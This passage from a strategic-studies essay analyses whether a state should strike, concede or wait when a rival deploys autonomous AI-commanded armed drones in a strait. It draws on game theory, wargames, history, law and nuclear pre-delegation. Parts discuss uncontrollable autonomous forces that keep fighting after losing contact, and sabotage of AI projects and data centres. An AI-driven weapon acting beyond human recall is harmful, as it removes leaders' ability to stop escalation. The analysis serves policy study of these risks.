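Delay makes sense if its likely benefit to B outweighs the danger it adds. In this example, waiting one more day lowers B's payoff by about 0.07. If talks might persuade A to remove its machines and leave B's ships alone, B would end up with 1 instead of 0.37. Another day of talks is therefore worthwhile if the chance of success that day is above about 11 percent. That is a demanding standard for diplomacy, though a lower daily risk would reduce the chance required.

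Better intelligence can also be worth waiting for. Suppose B's experts think F is equally likely to be 1 percent or 9 percent. The average is 5 percent, slightly over the threshold, so B should concede if it has to choose immediately. But if three days of reconnaissance would reveal F, B could wait, then strike if F is 1 percent and concede if it is 9 percent. That plan is worth about 0.18 after allowing for the danger during the wait. If the reconnaissance took ten days, the plan would be worth −0.31, and B should concede immediately.

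Governments may be too quick to conclude that time is against them. NDU Press (2016) warns that security policy strongly favours detecting threats early, and that asking only whether earlier action would have helped can lead to avoidable violence. It gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis, in which President Kennedy may have exaggerated the threat from the Soviet weapons. B could make the same mistake about R. If F is 4.5 percent and B believes R is 10 percent when it is really 4 percent, B will attack even though holding firm would have been safer.

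### What the formal models add

Game theorists have studied first strikes in more detail, mostly with nuclear weapons in mind. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, starts from the standard worry that when war looks likely, a first strike can seem the least bad choice, even if terrible retaliation is sure to follow. He identifies four general conditions under which nobody strikes, even though striking first would be an advantage in a war. He concludes that strategists have focused too narrowly on first-strike advantages, because stability depends on how several factors interact. In the strait, for example, when F is 8 percent, striking (−0.68) is better for B than holding firm (−1.10), but B concedes because conceding is better than both.

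*Stability and the lack of control* (Powell, 2009), a chapter from Powell's 1990 book on nuclear deterrence, analyzes a class of such games. With two nuclear superpowers, the probability of a general nuclear exchange in these games is zero. Powell then adds more powers and asks how likely war has to seem before a first strike is justified, which he calls the threshold of inevitability. With M powers, the crisis is completely stable if every power's threshold is higher than (M − 1)/M, which is about 67 percent for three powers and 75 percent for four. Failing to meet this condition does not make war certain.

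Powell's result offers little reassurance to A. It concerns a class of games in which the probability of catastrophe is zero, and a crisis with a constant risk of accidental catastrophe cannot belong to that class. A deliberately gives up that kind of stability when it fields its drones.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, study a different problem, which is that two sides may see the same situation slightly differently. In their model, two armed groups repeatedly decide whether to keep the peace or attack. If war comes, a group does best as the only attacker, worse if both attack at once, and worst if it is attacked by surprise. They distinguish a predatory motive for war, what a group gains by attacking a peaceful rival, from a preemptive motive, what it saves by attacking at the same time as an aggressive rival instead of being caught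 unprepared.

If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, only the predatory motive matters. Peace can last as long as it is worth at least as much as a successful surprise attack. Chassang and Padro i Miquel then give each group its own slightly inaccurate reading of the value of peace. For equally armed groups, peace now survives only if

value of lasting peace > payoff from surprise attack + (payoff from simultaneous attack − payoff to the victim)

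This condition holds however small the inaccuracies become, because a group whose reading is only just good enough for peace cannot tell whether its rival's reading is slightly better or worse. It has to allow for roughly an even chance that the rival will attack, and at those odds the harm from being caught unprepared matters a great deal.

In Schelling's example, peace is worth 1 and a surprise attack 0.5, so peace is secure with perfect information. Under the stricter condition, the right-hand side is 0.5 + (0 + 0.5) = 1. That equals the value of peace, so a slightly more rewarding surprise attack would lead to war. Schelling's states were safer because he assumed that both knew all the relevant figures, but in the strait, A and B would probably disagree about how dangerous the drones were.

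Weapons affect the two motives differently. More destructive weapons make war less attractive to an attacker, but they can also make it much worse to be the victim. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that very destructive weapons like nuclear bombs tend to deter, because when destruction is nearly total it hardly matters who attacked first. Weapons of intermediate power, like semi-automatic guns, can make war more likely. The danger is greatest when weapons hurt the side that moves second much more than the side that moves first. The published version, *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* (2010), also reports that adding weapons can help or harm peace depending on how many each side already has.

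A's conventionally armed drones may resemble the guns more than the bombs. Timing would matter because the drones could destroy ships and radars, and the side that acted first might save most of its own. This extrapolates from the model, which does not include autonomy. Both states in the strait also have nuclear weapons, which might restrain them.

In the model, unequal strength can also help preserve peace, because the stronger side has little to fear and the weaker side gains little by striking first. The weaker side still needs enough weapons to deter an unprovoked attack. Another result is that the expectation of outside intervention can help, even if the intervention comes late, because it makes a surprise attack less disastrous for the victim. By the same reasoning, an ally that could quickly replace B's lost radar coverage might reduce B's need to strike.

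Since neither group can concede, the model can show when fear pushes two sides towards war, but not when it makes one of them give way. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) comes closer to that question. In some conflicts, a side that expects aggression becomes more aggressive itself, and economists call the two sides' actions strategic complements. In others, such as the game of chicken, it becomes more cautious, and the actions are called strategic substitutes. The paper finds that expecting aggression makes a side more aggressive when both sides would lose little from a conflict and moving first brings a large advantage, and more cautious otherwise. A needs B to become more cautious, so A should worry if its drones are easy to knock out in a surprise attack and B would lose little from the fighting.

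These conclusions are sensitive to how the model is set up. In *Crisis stability games*, Bracken and Shubik (1993) solved two versions of an escalation model that covered both conventional and nuclear war. The solution could switch from no preemption to preemption depending on the structure of the game and the values they gave to its outcomes. In the illustration above, moving F from 3 to 8 percent likewise reverses B's choice, and no one could measure F accurately enough in a real crisis to tell those two values apart.

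### How often states have preempted

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Reiter found only three preemptive wars among the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967, which Israel opened by attacking Egypt's air force. Their rarity suggests that fear of attack does not easily drive states to war.

Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page, gives a standard explanation for why preemptive wars should be rare, which is that the advantage of striking first has to exceed the costs of war and seldom does. A government that attacks first may also lose the support of friendly countries. In October 1973 Israel had some hours' warning that Egypt and Syria were about to attack but did not strike first, partly because it feared losing American support. B would face similar costs, and in the illustration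 a fairly small one was enough to change its decision.

The teaching page also explains why counting preemptive wars may understate the effect of first-strike advantages. Even a small advantage reduces the range of deals that both sides would prefer to fighting, so it can contribute to a war that starts for some other reason and that historians would not call preemptive.

Reiter's count also includes only wars, and B hopes to disable the drones without starting one. Trinkunas and Lin mention the Stuxnet virus, discovered in 2010, with which the United States and Israel allegedly sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The attack was preventive rather than preemptive, since Iran was not about to use a nuclear weapon, and it did not lead to war. A list of wars leaves out such operations, so it can't show how often governments choose them. *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive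 Wars* (Lindley, 2006) examines how often states fight both types of war, because the customs of states help form international law. B's lawyers would find it harder to identify customs that apply to covert sabotage, since governments seldom admit to it.

A stronger reply to Reiter is that his data contain no forces like A's. In his cases, leaders feared that another government would decide to attack, but they could hope that it would change its mind or that they had misread its intentions. B believes the drones may attack regardless of what A's government intends, so reassurance from A would not remove the danger. Attacking unmanned machines might also do B less political damage than attacking soldiers, because it need not kill anyone.

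This reply is easy to overstate. The mobilisation plans of 1914 were hard to stop once they had begun, and some historians argue that they took the decision away from politicians, though others disagree. If those historians are right, the First World War, one of Reiter's three preemptive wars, involved forces that leaders only partly controlled. One disputed case is weak evidence of how often B would strike, but it suggests that loss of control and preemption can occur together.

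If Reiter is also right that no state has practised brinkmanship since 1945, the historical record has no example of a government in B's position, and wargames are the nearest substitute. Preemptive wars are rare, which is good evidence that leaders who fear another government usually find an alternative to attacking first. It is much weaker evidence about what leaders would do if they feared a machine and thought they could switch it off without a war.

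## Why autonomous forces are unusual targets

B can switch off A's forces without a war only if the strike risk, F, is low, and it should prefer striking to holding firm only when F is below the waiting risk, R. An attack on the machines could end in catastrophe if A's leaders retaliated and the fighting spread, if the surviving machines reacted on their own, or if A mistook the attack for the start of a nuclear war. The lack of a crew makes only the first of these less likely.

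### No crew to lose

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, explains the difference with a theory he calls remote-controlled restraint. A drone is a smaller loss for a state than an aircraft with people in it, so the state's leaders feel less need to weaken the attacker and are less angry.

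He tested the theory with seven wargames involving 28 players, all with military experience. In the scenario, an American ally called Dakastan has a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia, and Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. Everything else in the scenario was the same. Each team played a military planning staff and had thirty minutes to recommend a response to its commander.

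All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, while none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, a show of force or flights further from the border, and one player summed up his team's view as "We are not going to war over a Predator." Seven games is a tiny sample, but if the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, there was only a 1 in 35 chance, or about 3 percent, that they would be the three that lost a crew.

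Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths alone don't explain the difference.

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, during a tense period after Washington had left the nuclear agreement with Iran. The aircraft cost about $130 million, but President Trump stressed that nobody had been in it and said a crew would have made "a big, big difference". He came close to ordering airstrikes but called them off as disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States responded with a cyber attack instead. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the lack of a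 crew with keeping the incident from starting a wider war.

Trump also suggested that the shootdown had been a mistake by a "loose and stupid" Iranian commander. Leys (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, treats this as an example of how a claim of error can help leaders back down. He had argued earlier, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, that governments might blame a technical glitch for the same reason. If B shot down a few of A's drones, A could say that a faulty machine had provoked B and choose not to retaliate.

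These findings suggest that A's leaders would respond mildly to losing a few drones. The findings are less useful for predicting the response to an attack on several hundred. Lin-Greenberg warns that repeated losses could bring harsher retaliation, especially if they damage a state's ability to carry out military operations, and A's drones are its means of winning the strait. One of his drone teams also threatened military retaliation for any further attack and planned to send fighter escorts with future drones, which would put people back in danger.

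The lack of a crew can also make clashes more common. Lin-Greenberg reports that in another of his wargames, leaders were more prone to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected little retaliation. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may also lower the political threshold for using force, because the state that owns them thinks the risk is small. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, describes the likely result as more frequent but generally less intense conflicts. That might be preferable when people control every weapon, but in the strait, each small clash would be another chance for A's software to misread what was happening.

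The Predator in the wargames and the Global Hawk over the Gulf were also unarmed, and neither was connected to software that could fire missiles. The Americans had time to discuss how much losing a machine mattered. A's command software might respond before A's leaders had that discussion, and it would distinguish lost drones from lost crews only if somebody had programmed or trained it to.

### Scattered drones and shared command

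B would have to attack hundreds of drones, and destroying most of them may not be enough. Leys describes an American test of about one hundred small drones that coordinated with each other after a fighter jet released them. Such a swarm can keep working after losing some of its members, whereas a fleet built around one expensive aircraft loses most of its strength when that aircraft goes down.

Suppose A has 300 drones that contribute equally and independently to an R of 10 percent. If B destroys 270, the remaining 30 carry a risk of about 1 percent. But if the attack makes each survivor four times as likely to start a catastrophe, perhaps because the drones now treat every ship as hostile, the remaining risk is about 4 percent. In the earlier example, a risk of that size was enough to make B concede. B therefore needs to know both how many drones would survive and how they would behave.

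The software that assigns the targets may be easier to stop. If it runs in a single data centre, B could disable it in one operation, which would also prevent the software from firing A's coastal missiles. A could reduce this weakness by copying the software to several sites or putting more of it on the drones. Copies would be harder to destroy but harder to keep up to date, and drones that made more of their own decisions would depend less on orders from shore, including orders to stop.

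B would also lose some of the political advantage of attacking machines if it struck a data centre, the most valuable target. The drones matter least, and B can attack them with less political risk because they are at sea with nobody in them. A data centre is probably on A's territory, with technicians and guards inside and perhaps a town nearby, so an attack on it might kill people.

Two drone attacks in June 2025 showed how much damage a surprise operation can do to military equipment in known locations. On 1 June, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones that its security service had smuggled into Russia in trucks. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and took about a year and a half to prepare. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, including strategic bombers, while American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed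 about 10. Even by the American estimate, the losses were serious because Russia no longer builds some of the bombers involved.

On 13 June, Israel began a twelve-day war with Iran. While its air force bombed targets across the country, Israeli agents used drones and other weapons hidden inside Iran to attack air defences and missile launchers. The attacks helped Israeli aircraft operate over Iran and reduced the number of missiles Iran could fire at once. Iran still launched ballistic missiles at Israel that evening, and fired more than 500 before the ceasefire.

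Both operations worked best against stationary targets, such as parked bombers and radars, and neither came close to disarming the enemy. This kind of attack would suit A's command centre better than drones moving around at sea. B would also need to start preparing long before the crisis, since Ukraine's preparations took far longer than most crises last. If A found B's hidden weapons, it would have good reason to fear an attack and act first.

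Both cases show that a state can damage an important part of its enemy's forces at low cost, which may lead a government in B's position to underestimate F. Neither shows that B could disable A's forces and avoid a war, because Ukraine and Russia were already fighting and Israel used its attack to open a much larger campaign.

### The proposal to sabotage AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, use the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for deterring a dangerous AI programme by threatening its data centres. They argue that no major power can safely let a rival race towards superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A rival that succeeds may dominate everyone else, and one that loses control of the system puts everyone in danger. Each power therefore has reason to sabotage the other's project before it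 succeeds, with methods ranging from covert interference with model training to physical attacks on data centres. Since both powers know this, neither should attempt the race.

Hendrycks and his co-authors compare the arrangement to mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. They consider such projects relatively easy to sabotage and think the arrangement could be stable if states maintain it. They recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, make their data centres more transparent to other governments, and build them far from cities.

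Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticised the MAIM proposal in a 2025 commentary, questioning how well the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. Nuclear states with a secure second strike can wait, but sabotage has to happen before the rival's project succeeds, so a government that detects the project late may feel it has to act at once. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, presents it as a description of the position the major powers are already in, and its proponents have replied that they do not advocate attacks. That answers the charge of recommending sabotage, but it leaves open whether the position is stable, which is the relevant question here.

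*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic to deterrence but also identifies a weakness in it. Hendrycks and colleagues treat physical attack as a last resort, but the paper argues that better surveillance and security may make covert sabotage and cyber attacks ineffective. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. Similarly, protecting A's command software better against covert interference could make B more likely to consider bombing it.

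The proposal concerns projects under development, whereas A's forces are already deployed. Wrecking a training run may remove the danger for months, and the unfinished model has no missiles to respond with. Wrecking the data centre that commands A's drones would leave the drones at sea, still armed. Attacking a project is also preventive rather than preemptive, so diplomats have more time than they would in the strait.

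### What happens when the link fails

Militaries value autonomous weapons partly because they can fight without a connection. This could make it riskier than it sounds for B to jam A's drones or cut them off from their commanders instead of destroying them. Leys cites an American research programme, Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, that was developing software to let teams of drones work together where an enemy had blocked satellite navigation and communications. If A's drones have similar software, they may keep fighting after losing the link, and A would be unable to call them back.

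Forces out of contact continue with their last instructions. The Battle of New Orleans took place in January 1815, two weeks after British and American negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic. Leys imagines a modern version in which an autonomous torpedo launcher on the seabed loses contact during a war, does not receive news of the ceasefire, and sinks a passing warship during peace talks.

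A more dangerous case occurred during the Cuban missile crisis, when American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had been unable to reach Soviet command for two days, the temperature inside had climbed to 45 degrees Celsius, and some of the crew thought the Americans were trying to kill them. Leys reports that Vasili Arkhipov, the second-in-command, refused to agree to a nuclear launch because he did not believe the submarine was under attack. The crew's isolation made outside signals harder to interpret, and the safeguard was Arkhipov's doubt about the obvious interpretation. A drone in the same position would allow for other explanations only as far as its designers had managed to program it to.

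Leys proposes two safeguards. One is a switch that signals to a machine whether a war is going on, operated over a simple, robust communications system. Very-low-frequency radio, for instance, carries too little information to steer a submarine but enough to signal that the fighting has ended. The other is a timer. If a machine receives no signal for a set period, such as 72 hours, it stops searching for targets and fires only in immediate self-defence.

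If A's drones had such a timer, B could jam them for three days and then face a much less dangerous fleet. F might then be quite low. If the drones instead became more aggressive when they lost contact, jamming would be among the worst things B could do. B cannot tell the two kinds apart by watching them, and A has reasons to keep B uncertain. If A wanted to use the drones for coercion, it would not want B to know that jamming made them safer.

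Cutting the link could also spoil a settlement. Suppose A agrees to withdraw its forces, but B's jamming prevents the order from reaching them. If one of A's drones then sinks a ship, the agreement could collapse, and A could plausibly blame B for the loss of control. Unless B is confident that drones that lose contact will stand down, it has an interest in leaving A able to recall them, even if it is attacking other parts of the system.

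### Systems built to retaliate

A could make attacking more dangerous for B by programming its forces to retaliate automatically, as the Soviet Union partly did for its nuclear weapons with Perimeter. If B expects that jamming a drone or attacking the data centre will bring a volley of missiles, F rises sharply. But automated forces will sometimes detect an attack that hasn't happened and fire on B anyway, so automatic retaliation also makes waiting riskier for B.

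Suppose automatic retaliation raises F from 3 to 50 percent, but the system has a 0.1 percent chance each day of starting a catastrophe over a false alarm. Over thirty days, that risk adds up to about 3 percent and raises R from 10 percent to nearly 13. With the stakes used earlier, where B's position is worth 1 and a catastrophe is a loss of 20, B now does better by conceding than by striking or holding firm, so A gets what it wanted.

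But A's own system also threatens A. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 20 for each side, leaving the system on for another thirty days after B withdrew would give each an expected loss of about 0.6. For A, that is more than half the value of the strait. If the catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, the expected loss is about 3, or three times the strait's value. Automatic retaliation makes sense for A only if A can switch the system off soon after winning.

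The false-alarm rate in this example is invented, but such errors do happen. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries mistook American or British jets for hostile targets three times. A US Defense Science Board review, which Leys quotes, found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. People made the final decision in 1988, when the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes relied on reports from their ship's computerised defence system and shot down an Iranian airliner they believed was a military aircraft.

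Someone could also cause a false alarm deliberately. Leys describes how an adversary or a third party might feed a machine misleading signals to make it fire first. A system that retaliates when attacked would be especially vulnerable, since a third party that wanted the system's owner and a rival to fight would only need to imitate an attack by the rival.

Designers could instead use the fact that a machine has no life to protect. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, report the argument that weapons without an instinct for self-preservation could delay returning fire. Leys proposes a similar rule, under which a swarm should take the first hit before it shoots back, unless people are in danger. In his example, an approaching missile threatens to destroy 5 to 10 percent of a swarm. The drones are allowed to dodge the missile, but not to fire at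 the launcher until the missile has exploded. This rule would prevent many accidental battles, and the losses would usually be bearable.

A safeguard that kept A's drones from responding to a first attack would also make the swarm a more inviting target. If B knew about it, B could attack at lower risk, and a large enough attack might leave few drones to respond. A government that wanted only to patrol a border could accept that weakness for the sake of safety. A government trying to frighten its rival probably would not, so the drones most useful for that purpose are likely to have the fewest safeguards.

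### When a conventional strike looks nuclear

Even if B hits its intended target, A may misunderstand why B attacked. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) studied this danger in systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, like B's radar in the strait. He calls the growing connection between non-nuclear weapons and nuclear forces "entanglement" and describes three ways a conventional attack on a shared system could lead to nuclear war.

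One risk is crisis instability, the "use it or lose it" problem. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) suggests that during a crisis China may plan to launch its missiles on warning of an attack. If it did, an American strike on Chinese warning systems, meant only to help conventional forces, could make leaders in Beijing fear that they were about to lose the chance to launch.

Another route to escalation is misinterpreted warning, in which the victim mistakenly sees a conventional attack on its radars or communications as preparation for a nuclear one. Even if it does not fear for the survival of its weapons, it may think that a nuclear war is coming and try to deter it with a threat or a limited strike.

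Acton calls the third mechanism the damage-limitation window. Some states plan to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as they can if a war turns nuclear. If their command system is under attack, they may worry that they will soon be unable to carry out those plans. Acton thinks that American operations of this kind against Russia or China would almost certainly fail. But leaders who do not fully understand this might still be reluctant to give up the opportunity, so the pressure exists even when both sides can retaliate.

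Acton's argument concerns sensors and communications, but it extends easily to AI command software. If A's software uses data from the radars that watch for nuclear missiles, or sends its orders over a network that also serves nuclear forces, an attack on the software could leave A partly blind. B may not know about these connections, and A may not know all of them either, especially if different parts of its military added them over several years. Acton (2019) expects similar dangers in a conflict between any two nuclear-armed states, although his research covers only the United States, Russia and China.

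Cyber operations do not avoid the problem, because the victim would see them. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* explains why a government might be tempted by limited or reversible attacks on a rival's command system early in a crisis. Such attacks would be hidden from the public, show a willingness to take risks, and bring an advantage if fighting followed. But Acton warns that a state may mistake cyber espionage against its warning systems for a destructive attack, since both begin with an intruder in the network. B therefore faces a risk even before it decides to strike. If A discovered the reconnaissance that B needed to estimate F, that discovery could set off the catastrophe whose risk B was trying to measure.

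Kroenig and Massa dispute this theory in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*. They argue that it relies on a false "use it or lose it" logic and that states have often used dual-capable weapons without causing a nuclear war. They also say such systems may even strengthen deterrence. Recent events give them some support. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar in May 2024, and in June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers that belonged to Russia's nuclear forces. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons.

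Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, though, so Russia had little reason to think that a Ukrainian nuclear strike would follow. If B, a nuclear power, blinded one of A's radars during a crisis, A would have to consider that a nuclear strike might follow. The Ukrainian cases are good evidence that damage to a nuclear system doesn't automatically lead to nuclear use, but they are poor evidence about how a state might misinterpret warning, because that depends on what it thinks its attacker could do next.

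States can reduce these dangers before a crisis. Acton considers unilateral steps the most promising, starting with making officials aware that an attack on a shared system may have a conventional purpose. He also suggests a norm against any cyber interference with command systems, though he admits it would be very hard to define and enforce. However, A could benefit from entanglement, because B would be more afraid to interfere with A's drone software if it also served A's nuclear forces. This would also expose A's nuclear command to errors in software that A does not fully control.

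### Whether the law would allow B to strike

B's allies and public would want to know whether an attack on the drones was legal, and their support could decide whether the attack was worth making. Leys argues that people who see their leaders' use of force as illegal are less likely to back a war, and that military lawyers can influence whether an operation happens. The United Nations Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Its article on self-defence refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about whether a state may act before that happens.

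Leys follows the Caroline standard, named after a steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because rebels in Canada were using it. The standard allows force before an attack only when the need for self-defence is "instant, overwhelming" and leaves no time to deliberate. He takes a finer classification from the legal scholar Ashley Deeks. Anticipatory self-defence meets the Caroline standard. Pre-emptive self-defence aims to stop a particular course of action that will soon become an attack. Preventive self-defence answers a serious threat when nobody knows when or where the attack will come. The legal case generally weakens as the attack becomes less immediate.

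A force beyond its owner's control fits this scheme badly, because B's reasons for striking are partly preemptive and partly preventive. B could argue that clear evidence of an attack might come only after a ship had sunk. But without evidence of any particular attack, its case is close to Deeks's preventive category. B's argument would also justify attacking any armed autonomous system near a disputed border, even if its owner had made no threat. B's case looks weak under the Caroline standard until there is a specific sign of danger, such as drones manoeuvring to attack a ship.

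B would need more than an honest belief in the danger to justify a claim of self-defence. Leys notes that the International Court of Justice, in its *Oil Platforms* judgment, treated the need for self-defence as an objective question and put the burden of proof on the state claiming it. He expects autonomous weapons to push the law further in this direction, since nobody can question a machine about what it believed. B would have to show what the drones were doing, and A would hold most of the data. A's public statement that it could not rule out escalation would help B, but it would not show that an attack was about to happen.

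B's legal position might be unclear even after a drone had attacked. In its *Nicaragua* judgment, the court distinguished sending armed fighters into another country, which can be an armed attack, from supplying weapons to people there, which is not. Leys asks which category covers a machine that attacks without a human order. The answer is easy if a soldier told it to fire, but if nobody did, a court might compare the machine to a supplied weapon and deny B a right of self-defence. The court's treatment of naval mines offers little guidance, because it declined to rule out that mining a single warship could be enough to justify self-defence.

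A might also claim that the attack was not its act, since no official had ordered it. Leys expects states to make such arguments because they would benefit from them, though he does not say that courts would agree. A's claim would be weaker than most, such as one about an unexpected malfunction, because A deployed the drones knowing that it could not fully control them and used that fact to threaten B.

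The law could also restrain A's response. If B disables drones without hurting anyone, A has lost only property, and Leys argues that proportionality may then forbid a response that endangers people. However, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, assumes that an attack on property can qualify as an armed attack. Leys also discusses the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's proposal that states pay compensation for harm their autonomous weapons cause, without having to accept moral blame. He suggests applying it to machines that fire in mistaken self-defence, which would give A and B a way to settle after an accident.

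## Pre-delegation as the rival's answer

If a disabling attack on A's forces looks too risky, B can instead loosen control of its own forces by delegating in advance the authority to use them. It may do so because it fears that an attack will destroy its command system before anyone can give an order, or that its leaders will decide too slowly. A's command software could sink a ship and fire on a radar before B's defence minister can respond. Horowitz argues that AI could speed up conventional war so much that leaders expect to lose before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, which would give them a reason to pre-delegate.

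Without pre-delegation, a state with a fragile command system may be tempted to strike first. Viktor Surikov, who worked on Soviet missiles for over thirty years, said in a 1993 interview that his country's basic posture was preemption, because well-informed leaders did not believe their forces could absorb an attack and respond. The interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon. Another former officer in the study denied that anyone on the Soviet side would have started a nuclear war. If Surikov was right, a force that could still retaliate after losing its leaders would have given Moscow less reason to strike first.

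### What B can hand over

| Form | What B settles in advance | Who judges the situation | Example in the strait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation to officers | When an officer may fire without asking | The officer | A captain may sink a drone that comes within a kilometre |
| Delegation to machines | What a machine may attack, and where | Software | Shore batteries shoot down whatever they classify as an attacking drone |
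| Automatic retaliation | A trigger and a fixed response | Nobody | Missiles launch if sensors detect explosions at B's command centre |

An officer with delegated authority can still decide that something looks wrong and hold fire. This makes officers safer than an automatic system, but it also gives A some reason to hope that they won't shoot. The risk of delegating also depends on the weapon, because B can apologise for a captain wrongly sinking a drone but not for a general wrongly launching a nuclear missile.

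### Always and never

Governments want their nuclear weapons always to work when leaders order their use, and never to work without that order. The political scientist Peter Feaver, who wrote a 1992 book on civilian control of American nuclear weapons, called this tension the always/never dilemma. Codes and locks make an unauthorised launch less likely, but a missile that needs a code from the capital can't be launched if the capital is destroyed before sending it. Giving field commanders the codes would let them fire without the capital, but a frightened or mistaken commander could then start a war.

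Suppose two officers control a missile. Each has a 95 percent chance of carrying out a valid order and a 1 percent chance of firing without one, independently of the other officer. If both must agree, a valid order succeeds about 90 percent of the time, and the chance of an unordered launch is 0.01 percent. If either can fire alone, a valid order succeeds 99.75 percent of the time, but the chance of an unordered launch rises to about 2 percent. Better training or equipment could improve both figures, but changing the rule improves one and worsens the other.

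The Soviet command system put heavy weight on preventing accidental or unauthorized launches. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter that draws on the few unclassified reports available, the supreme commander could not issue a launch order until the early-warning system had sent a "missile attack" signal. He could not order a first strike alone, because he and the defence minister would have had to order staff to generate the signal manually. But an enemy who destroyed the central command post and killed the leaders might have prevented any retaliation.

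A government can try to escape the dilemma by keeping tight control in peacetime and loosening it in a crisis. But control is then loosest when forces are on alert and officers most expect an attack, which makes them more likely to believe a false alarm.

### Eisenhower's instructions

American presidents secretly gave their commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) contained the first documentary proof. The archive, a research group in Washington, obtained the instructions themselves three years later, with some passages still secret. Burr's *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001) gives the fullest account.

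President Dwight Eisenhower began delegating authority to use nuclear weapons in advance in the mid-1950s, starting with weapons for defending American airspace. In May 1957 he authorised broader instructions, which officials spent more than two years drafting. The instructions allowed the commanders of American strategic bombers and of forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others, to use nuclear weapons if a major attack was under way and they had no time or no means to consult the president. Such attacks included a nuclear strike on the United States and a major assault on large American forces abroad.

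Burr points out that a conventional assault abroad could also have triggered the pre-delegated authority. If Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. He would have had to judge for himself whether the assault was major enough to justify it.

Eisenhower tried to keep the pre-delegated authority narrow. It lasted only until a commander could reach the president or a successor. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* summarises a 1957 draft that also limited commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets. At a June 1958 meeting, Eisenhower said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", although he accepted that a fast response might require more delegation. He wanted only six or seven senior commanders to read the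 instructions, and each to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

Delegated authority can spread further than a leader intends. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who studied the Pacific command at the time, later wrote that its commander, Admiral Harry Felt, regularly lost contact with Washington for part of the day. Felt had given similar authority to his subordinates, whose links to his headquarters also failed. Suppose each person with authority has a 0.5 percent chance of using it wrongly in a crisis. With seven commanders, there is about a 3.4 percent chance that at least one does so. If each commander passes the authority to five subordinates, 42 people hold it, and the chance rises to about 19 percent.

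The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson seem to have kept Eisenhower's instructions, so the arrangement probably lasted for years without an unauthorised nuclear attack. That is some evidence that careful wording and a small circle of senior officers can keep the risk low. But the conditions for using the authority never arose, so the officers' behaviour under those conditions was never tested.

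### How Perimeter worked

Perimeter was the Soviet answer to the danger that an American strike would kill everyone able to order retaliation. Nicholas Thompson, a journalist who investigated it for *Wired* magazine, described the sequence in a radio interview with Raz (2009). Together with *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, his account suggests these steps:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on and gives preliminary authority for retaliation.
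2. Sensors check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as seismic shocks.
3. If they detect any, the system tries to contact the leadership. If somebody answers, it takes no further action.
4. If nobody answers, launch authority passes to officers in a protected bunker.
5. The officers launch command rockets, which broadcast the launch order and codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes.
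6. The surviving missiles launch. Those in silos can do so without any action by their crews.

In this version, people make two decisions, one to switch the system on and one to launch the command rockets. Witnesses disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever removed the second decision by letting the sensors launch the rockets directly.

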